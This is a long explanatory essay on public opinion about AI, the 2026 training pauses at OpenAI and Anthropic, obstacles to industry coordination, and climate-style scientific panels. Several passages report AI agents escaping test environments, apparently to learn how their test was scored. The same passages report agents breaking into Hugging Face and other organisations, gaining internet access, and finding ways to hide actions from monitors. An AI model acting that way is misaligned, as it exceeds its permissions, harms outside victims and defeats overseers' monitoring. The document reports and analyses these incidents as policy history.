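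Harris told his audience in Vancouver that an AI developer in China would feel as they did if shown the same evidence. Gallup's survey does not test this, because its respondents had not seen his evidence, and people can expect AI to improve their lives while also fearing that it might escape control. But the survey does show that he would encounter very different existing attitudes to AI in China than in the United States. Husan Chahal, a researcher quoted by Cave, says many Asian governments present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. She thinks these governments may still be concerned about catastrophic risks but give them a lower priority.

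People who know more about AI do not always fear it more. In Germany, 26 per cent of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned about it, compared with 41 per cent of those who had heard little or nothing. But in about half of the countries Pew surveyed, better-informed people were more likely to expect job losses. These figures cannot show how learning about AI affects people's opinions, because people who like a technology tend to read more about it. They are still a reason not to assume that a better-informed public would be more afraid.

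People in different countries also trust different governments to regulate AI. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Pew asked the same question in 12 other countries, most of them middle-income, for *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026). There, China came first with 43 per cent, followed by the United States with 35 per cent and the European Union with 34 per cent.

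### Jobs, misinformation and loss of control

Job loss is the most widespread specific worry. In 34 of the 37 countries Pew surveyed, more people said AI would reduce the number of jobs than said it would increase it. The median share expecting fewer jobs was 55 per cent in high-income countries and 36 per cent in middle-income ones, where about a third of people were unsure.

How many people say they fear losing control of AI depends heavily on how they are asked. In September 2026 the pollster Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 per cent. But when 330 Americans shared their own fears in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), the study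 recorded only 49 mentions of AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 144 of jobs, 66 of irresponsible use by countries or businesses and 55 of misinformation.

Some of the gap may reflect real change, because AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the year and a half between the two polls. But Quinnipiac's question also suggested the danger to respondents, and it is easy to tell a pollster that one is somewhat concerned about extinction. The 73 per cent are people who expressed concern when prompted, and far fewer seem to worry about extinction otherwise.

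Roser compared five American surveys, all based on random samples, to see how much the wording of the question affects the answers. Pew found 52 per cent mainly concerned and 9 per cent mainly excited, with 37 per cent choosing a middle answer. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 per cent said harm and 34 per cent said good. The positive share was nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's survey as in Pew's, while the negative share was about the same. This suggests that about half the country is worried however the question is worded, and that most people who favour AI hold mild opinions.

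Survey answers change more when the question is about products instead of the technology. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* (Second Raven) points out that Americans divided almost evenly in 2025 when Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Answers also differ between risk to society and risk to individuals. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6 per cent considered AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7 per cent thought so for the average American.

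### How high AI ranks

A voter may worry about AI but never think about it when choosing a candidate. Political scientists call the importance people give an issue its salience, which often matters more to politicians than how many people hold an opinion.

The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That is high for such a new issue, but the poll asked about future concerns, and elections usually depend on current ones.

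In an NBC exit poll from the American midterm elections of November 2026, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Other issues mattered to more voters. In exit polls reported by CBS News (2026), about nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Boak, Yoo and Lodhi (2026), in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, found that more than half called corruption "crucial", not counting those who called it major.

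NBC's question also combined AI and data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of human extinction would both have said yes.

### What people think other people believe

Pollsters have asked many people what they think about AI, but apparently not what they believe others think. Harris's argument depends on these beliefs about others' views, and there is almost no direct evidence about them.

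The nearest evidence is about climate change. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 89 per cent wanted their government to do more to fight global warming and 69 per cent would give 1 per cent of their income to fight it. On average, people guessed that 43 per cent of their compatriots would give that much. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) also describes people as underestimating one another's support. Research in the United States and China has found similar mistakes among ordinary citizens and American political elites. The elites' mistakes matter more because they decide which laws to propose.

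People may also misjudge one another's views on AI, but we can't infer the direction of the error from the climate results. Andre and colleagues asked about willingness to pay, which people can easily doubt in others, and there is no agreed equivalent sacrifice for AI. According to Gallup's figures, a worried person in China who thinks most of her neighbours are optimistic about AI would be right.

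A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, comes a little closer. Nearly three quarters of Americans wanted slow and heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. Most still expected someone to build superhuman AI. This resembles the fatalism Harris describes, but it is not necessarily pluralistic ignorance, because people could know that most other Americans want a pause and still expect the companies to ignore them.

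### Whether warnings change minds

Experiments suggest that warnings about catastrophe can raise people's concern without leading them to act. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about it without reducing their worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People still worried more about the present harms than about catastrophe.

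*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and about children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. This complicates Harris's argument, because a campaigner who acts on these findings may win a law on chatbots for children without changing the race between developers. Both studies measured survey answers, so neither shows what people would do months later or how they would vote.

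*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell in which Harris appears, reached American cinemas in March 2026. It has been his best chance to repeat what he believes *The Day After* achieved. A cinema release is much less suited to creating common knowledge than a broadcast, because viewers go on different days, in small groups, and have already chosen the subject.

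The polls show no clear jump in concern after the film's release. Pew surveyed Americans in late June and describes opinion as relatively stable over the past year. Gallup (2026), which surveyed Americans with Bentley University in May, did find that views of AI had worsened after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. Neither survey separated people who had seen the film from those who had not, and a film could affect its viewers considerably without changing the national average.

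### Consumers and workers

Many people who worry about AI still use it. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In the United States, Gallup found that 68 per cent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 80 per cent of less frequent users and 74 per cent of people who had never tried it.

People can consistently worry about AI and still use it, because someone who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool and barely reduces the danger. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that among people aware of AI, majorities in 25 of Gallup's 37 countries expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country. Someone who expects AI to help them but not their country can use it and also ask the government to control it.

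Consumers can change a developer's mind about deployment. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with the newer GPT-5, and so many customers complained that it brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. But the model they wanted back was one that OpenAI had already had to correct for flattering people.

Organised workers have won limits on how employers use AI. American film and television writers struck in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Video game performers struck in 2024 and won a contract in 2025 that requires employers to get their consent before making digital copies of them. Both groups had unions and could stop production, which most people worried about their jobs cannot do. Each contract covers employers in only one industry, and neither affects what the frontier developers build or release.

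### Elections and local votes

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and some of their candidates had campaigned against data centres, where companies train and run AI. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made this the main issue of his Senate campaign, called his opponent Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. Amy Acton, who supported a statewide moratorium, was elected governor.

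Opposition to data centres may not explain either victory. News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio* reports that Democrats also won in Texas, South Carolina and Kansas, and that voters there and elsewhere named the economy, health care and the war with Iran as their top issues. Brown might have won without mentioning data centres. Still, politicians who heard his speeches and saw the result may now think that opposing data centres is politically safe.

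The clearest effect of public opinion on AI companies' plans came from local votes. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts are slightly higher. Many of the successful measures were milder than bans or halts to all planned construction, which is how Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes them. Some apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days.

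In Sunbury, Ohio, more than 78 per cent of voters approved a 25-megawatt limit that stands in the way of a $2 billion data centre Amazon had planned, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. In Upper Sandusky, an energy company withdrew its zoning request because of residents' opposition, before they voted for a ban. In Piqua, voters removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta, WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports.

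These votes were more about local concerns than the dangers that worry Harris. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones that people on their doorsteps kept bringing up utility bills and data centres, and campaigners elsewhere talked about water, pollution and farmland. Angela Huffman, who helped lead the campaign in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose AI. The votes also did not stop anyone from using it. Companies can still release new models from their existing data centres or build elsewhere, and many projects that already have approval keep their legal protection. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), a sceptical account from the libertarian Cato Institute, mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. If enough places refused data centres, a shortage of computing power could eventually slow both training and deployment, but 40 local measures, about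 half of them in one state, are far too few to cause one.

The votes turned private annoyance into common knowledge. A councillor in Ohio who once wondered whether only a few noisy residents objected now knows that four in five voters did in some nearby towns, and that developers have seen the same results. After the votes, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge to be more open and to avoid straining local power and water supplies. Voters' fear of uncontrollable AI might have a similar effect if they could express it as publicly and specifically. But a town that can refuse a building permit has no comparable power over what a model may do.

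### State laws on the models themselves

State legislatures have some of that power, and they have used it in California with SB 53, in New York with the RAISE Act and in Illinois with SB 315. The politics are unusually favourable to regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found broad support for regulation that did not depend on people's ideology or trust in government. Even the less popular regulatory designs scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In the United States, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 41 per cent of Americans feared federal regulation would not go far enough, while 27 per cent feared it would go too far. However, only 31 per cent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly.

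This support is broad but too mild to constrain a governor. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, although several polls had found majorities in favour of it. That stricter bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm before using or releasing their largest models. Newsom then asked a group of academic experts for advice, and their report became the basis of SB 53, which he signed a year later. Public concern probably helped to keep AI risk on the state's political agenda, but the experts had more visible influence on the law's content.

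SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and to describe how they applied it when they release a new model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. They must also summarise for the state the risks they find in their internal use of models, a kind of deployment the public never sees. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, relies more on the companies' self-interest. Private bodies approved by the state would certify AI systems, and a developer with a certificate would have a defence if someone sued it for harm.

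New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only with amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027. Under either law, a developer may release a model it considers dangerous if it makes the required disclosures and follows its own safety plan.

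## What AI developers said about the risk and what they did in 2026

California and New York largely let AI companies decide whether to release a model that may be dangerous, so the beliefs of the people who run those companies matter a great deal. If Harris is right that shared knowledge of the danger changes how companies deploy AI, it should do so first among these leaders, because there are few of them, they understand the technology, and they read one another's public statements.

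### What the leaders signed before 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No company stopped. Musk signed the letter, and in July he announced a new AI company, xAI. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He thinks researchers could have learned little from the models of that time about how later ones might go wrong, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way.

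In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the statement. Meta's leaders did not sign it. By the end of the year, Anthropic had released Claude 2, Google had released its first Gemini models, and competition among AI developers had sped up.

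The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, but none of the heads of the five frontier developers did. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship model within two months of the statement.

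Three of the five leaders had signed a description of the danger, but none had signed a request that would have stopped their own work. Each of the three had known since May 2023 that the other two called AI an extinction risk, yet it is hard to find a release that this knowledge delayed. Anthropic made the most definite promise of the period on its own, in a September 2023 policy that committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

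### A dropped pledge, and an attack by OpenAI's agents

Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the rewritten policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic paused now depended on how close its rivals were, whether or not they were being careful. This is an awkward condition because developers are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close.

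In mid-July, OpenAI's agents left their confined environment during a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, traces the employees' letter known as "Pacing the Frontier" to these incidents. A public list of signatures makes it easier for the timid researchers in Kuran's account to speak, since each can see how many colleagues already have.

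On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the company's own safety rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this and the Hugging Face attack as the company's reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from what succeeds. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

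Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then let this work resume piece by piece under tighter controls. New monitoring was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff were expected to halt the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitored work would need about 20 per cent more computing power. Because that need is continuing, it may prove a greater burden than the two weeks. The monitoring's value is uncertain, since AFP points out that OpenAI's own research in 2025 found that a model which knows about monitoring can learn to hide its intentions.

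OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after deciding it might be critically dangerous.

### September: an essay, a pause and an accord

On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) highlighted the remark that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". This is nearly the same argument Harris made, and it uses the same terms. Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He asked every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

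Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Musk and Hassabis also supported the proposal, but Mark Zuckerberg did not. ETV Bharat reported that on 15 September he implied the industry had no need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His position is coherent, because nobody needs an agreement if each company can tell when its own model is unsafe and waits until it has fixed it. But if a company gets this wrong, its customers and neighbours are harmed too.

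On 20 September another OpenAI agent exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and paused both training and internal use of its most capable models. On 23 September, during the pause, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. American and Chinese diplomats both sit on the Council, so this was closer to the meeting of households about the boiler than anything else that year. Each government could tell that the other had heard the warning, but not what the other thought of it.

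On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was also shelving a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

The next day President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, and The Brussels Times describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation. It was the only commitment that supporters and opponents of a slowdown made together that year, and they could agree on it because it did not include a slowdown.

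### The November outages

In mid-November a series of failures hit American computer systems. Microsoft's email stopped working on 12 November, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded departing flights nationwide the next day. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency also had trouble within the week. Many people suspected AI. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s reporting, describes panic buying of generators in the United States and Britain.

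The two largest failures appeared to have ordinary causes, according to preliminary findings reported in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Microsoft had introduced a software defect into its gateway servers in July. The defect caused no visible trouble until a routine switch in another service sent extra traffic through the servers while about 14 per cent of capacity was already out of use. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the remaining ones, and more than 80 per cent eventually failed. The FAA's old telecommunications equipment became unstable under about a thousand connection attempts every four or five seconds. Suspicion fell on two sites, including one where a contractor was installing a new router. The head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

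The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, nevertheless told Fox News that AI was the likely cause. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he relied on someone in the technology industry whom he did not name. Senator Mark Warner argued more plausibly in L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that AI now finds weaknesses in software so quickly that companies have to repair many systems at once, and that hurried repairs break things. This may well have contributed to some of the failures, but it does not obviously fit those involving a defect that had been in place since July or a new router.

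These outages are therefore not evidence that AI systems attacked anyone, and they should not count among the year's AI incidents. They do show that a crisis may be a poor warning when its cause is unclear. Wilkinson and colleagues found that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is plain, but here senior members of the same government gave the public different causes within days. The attack on Hugging Face affected far fewer people but did more to change companies' behavior, partly because OpenAI and outside investigators established what had happened.

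### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model before starting; no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

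Anthropic used the pause to work on safety and security. Dozens of engineers had already moved over from capabilities work, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company had also dealt with over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. It continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei admitted would make up some of the lost time. He said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January.

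The company also adopted a second limit, a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The aim is to slow AI's part in building its successors. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company gives up only the new model's advantage over the previous one for those 14 days.

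Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. The next morning, *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a short report by the Chinese business news service Yicai, covered both announcements, including OpenAI's declaration that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future.

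### What the companies delayed, and what they released

The table lists the main delays OpenAI and Anthropic announced, alongside models that they or their rivals released at about the same time.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | New models at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6 |
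| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | A test version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks in summer | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
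| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given in September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, in early November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

Developers kept releasing models during all of these pauses. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to release state-of-the-art models while saying they meant to moderate the pace of work, not stop it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the same level that had led it to suspend work on Astra in August. By then it had evidently come to trust its safeguards.

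A delay in training can still affect deployment, but only after a lag. The models released during the pauses were already finished or nearly so. If Anthropic's next model is late, customers will notice some time in 2027. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer edition of the same article, cites an estimate that the effects of a pause lasting beyond January might appear in the second half of 2027.

The companies changed how they deployed models internally more than how they deployed them to the public. OpenAI's staff could not use their best models for 11 days, and Anthropic now has a standing rule about how soon its researchers may use a new model to help develop its successor. GPT-6.1 Astra was the main exception to this pattern, which was closer to the opposite of what Musk had expected in September.

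In September, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two", spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. All of the delays were short by comparison, since six weeks is about a ninth of a year.

### Restraint that did not depend on anyone else

In the RAND model, no country gains by holding back alone. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each paused without requiring rivals to do the same. Some of the danger must therefore fall on the careless company itself. An AI developer whose agents break into other people's computers has to apologise to the victims, answer to investigators and explain itself to customers. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It would have had good reason to secure its laboratory even without competitors.

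This also explains why the pauses were short. A company that pauses to fix its own security has no reason to stay paused once the problem is fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* recounts that OpenAI sent teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments, and that they found unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training. Google, Meta and DeepSeek had not changed what they were doing, and OpenAI did not need them to before it resumed.

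Restraint that depends on others would mean a developer promising not to train beyond some limit as long as its rivals do not either, even if its own laboratory is in perfect order. No frontier developer made such an offer in 2026. The gap between the law Amodei wants and Anthropic's own practice gives a rough measure of how much further one developer might go. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a markedly stronger model to improve the next one, while Anthropic itself waits 14 days. The gap may partly reflect caution about an experiment, since Amodei expects the 14 days to lengthen. But it is roughly what one would expect from a company willing to wait longer if its competitors had to as well.

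In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz asks Dario Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and his only remaining grounds for objecting would be his belief in AI's benefits and in the possibility of building it safely. Other leaders could learn from his answer whether assurance about rivals could change his choice, but he has not given one.

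### Why the leaders made no joint commitment

Several things stood between the leaders' public support for slowing down and an agreement to do it.

Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, both rejected a slowdown. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had already contrasted OpenAI with Meta in August. Even within Meta, a shared fear of AI did not lead to agreement on slowing down. UA.News quotes its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, as saying that people must never accept handing society over to AI's control. If one company openly refuses to slow down, the others lose the assurance they need that their rivals will do the same, unless the company refusing is so far behind that they can ignore it.

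Those who did agree had different limits in mind and lacked a focal point. On 30 November Amodei proposed limits on time and on AI's role in its own improvement, enforced by a regulator that could also forbid a release. OpenAI proposed a ceiling on intelligence but, according to UA.News, did not say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. It suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Two companies could therefore keep to the ceiling in good faith but disagree about where it was.

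They also have old reasons to distrust one another. Musk, for example, sued OpenAI in 2024. Lotz reports disagreement even within Anthropic, where some employees have come to believe that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, an idea Amodei has rejected. A rival deciding whether to stop would want to know which of these views will guide Anthropic in two years.

Competition law is a more unusual obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that restrain trade. The standard example is an agreement between competitors to produce less, which leaves customers with fewer products and usually higher prices. Two developers that agreed to delay their next models would be doing something very similar, and a safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on members bidding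 against one another on price was needed because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to accept this as a defence.

The law allows companies to jointly ask the government for rules that would bind them all. A company may also slow down after reading that a rival has done so, provided the two have not agreed on it. Almost everything that happened in 2026 took one of these forms: letters, essays, unilateral pauses and a document signed at the White House. Saying "we will stop if you will" is legally risky, though it is what two sides in a coordination game most need to tell each other. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A company that only wanted an excuse not to slow down would have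 had little reason to ask, though the law could serve as one. Even a complete exemption from the law would leave out Chinese developers, who are not bound by American promises.

Finally, nobody could check whether developers were doing what they said. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. A competitor that was holding back because it thought OpenAI had stopped would have been wrong for those three weeks. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group of evaluators, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.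 In its November statement, OpenAI complained that it too has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

### Whether clarity worked

Someone who agrees with Harris can point to the order of events. For three years, general warnings about extinction had produced little besides signatures. Then a single well-documented attack gave everyone in the industry the same facts at the same time, and within weeks the company responsible had stopped some of its most valuable work. Other companies learned from that failure too. Amodei had asked them to act as if it had been their own, and in November his company did, giving up six weeks of a lead that he measures in months. In February the same company had dropped its pledge to pause, so it was acting more cautiously than its policy required. That is hard to explain if leaders respond only to the rewards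 for racing.

Each public statement also made the next one easier to make. In his reply to Amodei, Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators, although Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given them all the access it promised. By December, most leaders of AI companies had said that AI should slow down, so a leader who said it was agreeing with most of his rivals.

However, companies acted mostly on what they learned about defects in their own systems, as any careful manufacturer would. Anthropic had found break-ins by its own models in July, so even its November delay was not purely a response to someone else's accident. Harris's argument depends on companies holding back from a danger they create together, and that part of their behaviour hardly changed. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)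 think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances even if it became law. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence outright.

The second reading fits the year better. Every pause that ended did so when the company was satisfied with its own repairs, and no company waited for a rival. But the repairs were real and expensive, and it took a demonstration rather than an argument to get companies to make them. Anthropic's delay could become stronger evidence for Harris's view. If the company is still not satisfied in January and its competitors have moved ahead, it will have to decide whether to keep waiting despite a competitive disadvantage that November's six-week delay had not yet caused.

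## Scientific bodies that could give governments a common account of the risk

AI companies changed course in 2026 mostly because of what they found in their own systems. Governments cannot look inside those systems, so they depend on what developers publish, on a few testing institutes and on scientists who often disagree. When governments were in a similar position over ozone and the climate, they commissioned scientific assessments, in which a large group of experts reviews the existing research and reports what it shows, what it leaves open and how confident they are. Two groups now do this for AI. If governments trusted these groups' reports, and could see that other governments did too, the reports might do for states roughly what the engineer's meeting did for the twelve households.

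### How the climate panel writes a report

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report, nominate experts, and elect a bureau of scientists, which chooses the authors. The authors do no new research for the report. They write several drafts and answer thousands of comments from governments and other experts. The final report can exceed two thousand pages, with a summary for policymakers of a few dozen pages.

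Governments accept the full report as a whole but approve the summary line by line. Delegates and authors go through the draft together, and the chair moves on from a sentence only once no government objects to it. The authors can refuse any wording that the full report does not support, but governments can still weaken or remove a sentence. In Madrid in 1995, governments argued at length over how to describe human influence on the climate before settling on "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income and might have embarrassed some governments in the coming treaty negotiations.

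IPCC authors are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. They may write that keeping warming below 2 °C requires emissions to fall by a certain amount, but not that governments should cut them or that particular governments should cut the most.

An IPCC cycle lasts six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and approving the text has become harder as climate change has become more political. In March 2023 governments set aside five days to approve one summary and needed seven. The scientists' certainty also grew slowly. In 2001 they called it "likely" (a chance of at least two in three) that people had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 they raised this to nine in ten. They did not call human influence on the climate "unequivocal" until 2021, twenty-six years after they had called it "discernible".

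### What makes governments listen

In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas explained why governments sometimes follow scientists even against their apparent interests. When a problem is new and technical, a government may not know what its interests are. It then turns to what Haas called an epistemic community, a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, a way of testing claims and a policy goal. His best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean. Countries with very poor relations joined the same clean-up plan, and those that did the most to reduce pollution tended to have marine scientists in their ministries.

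AI researchers only partly fit this description. They largely agree on how to test a model, but not on whether or how AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want different policies. A government can choose the experts whose advice it prefers.

*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) found that technical information influences decisions only if its users consider it salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it answers users' questions in time for them to use it, credible if the science is sound, and legitimate if those who produced it treated everyone's interests fairly. Efforts to improve one often damage another. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the summaries more legitimate but delays them and raises suspicion that diplomats have edited the science. The trade-off is sharper for AI because the people who know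 most about the leading models work for the companies that sell them. Including those people on a panel makes it better informed but gives outsiders a reason to doubt it.

### Two panels for AI

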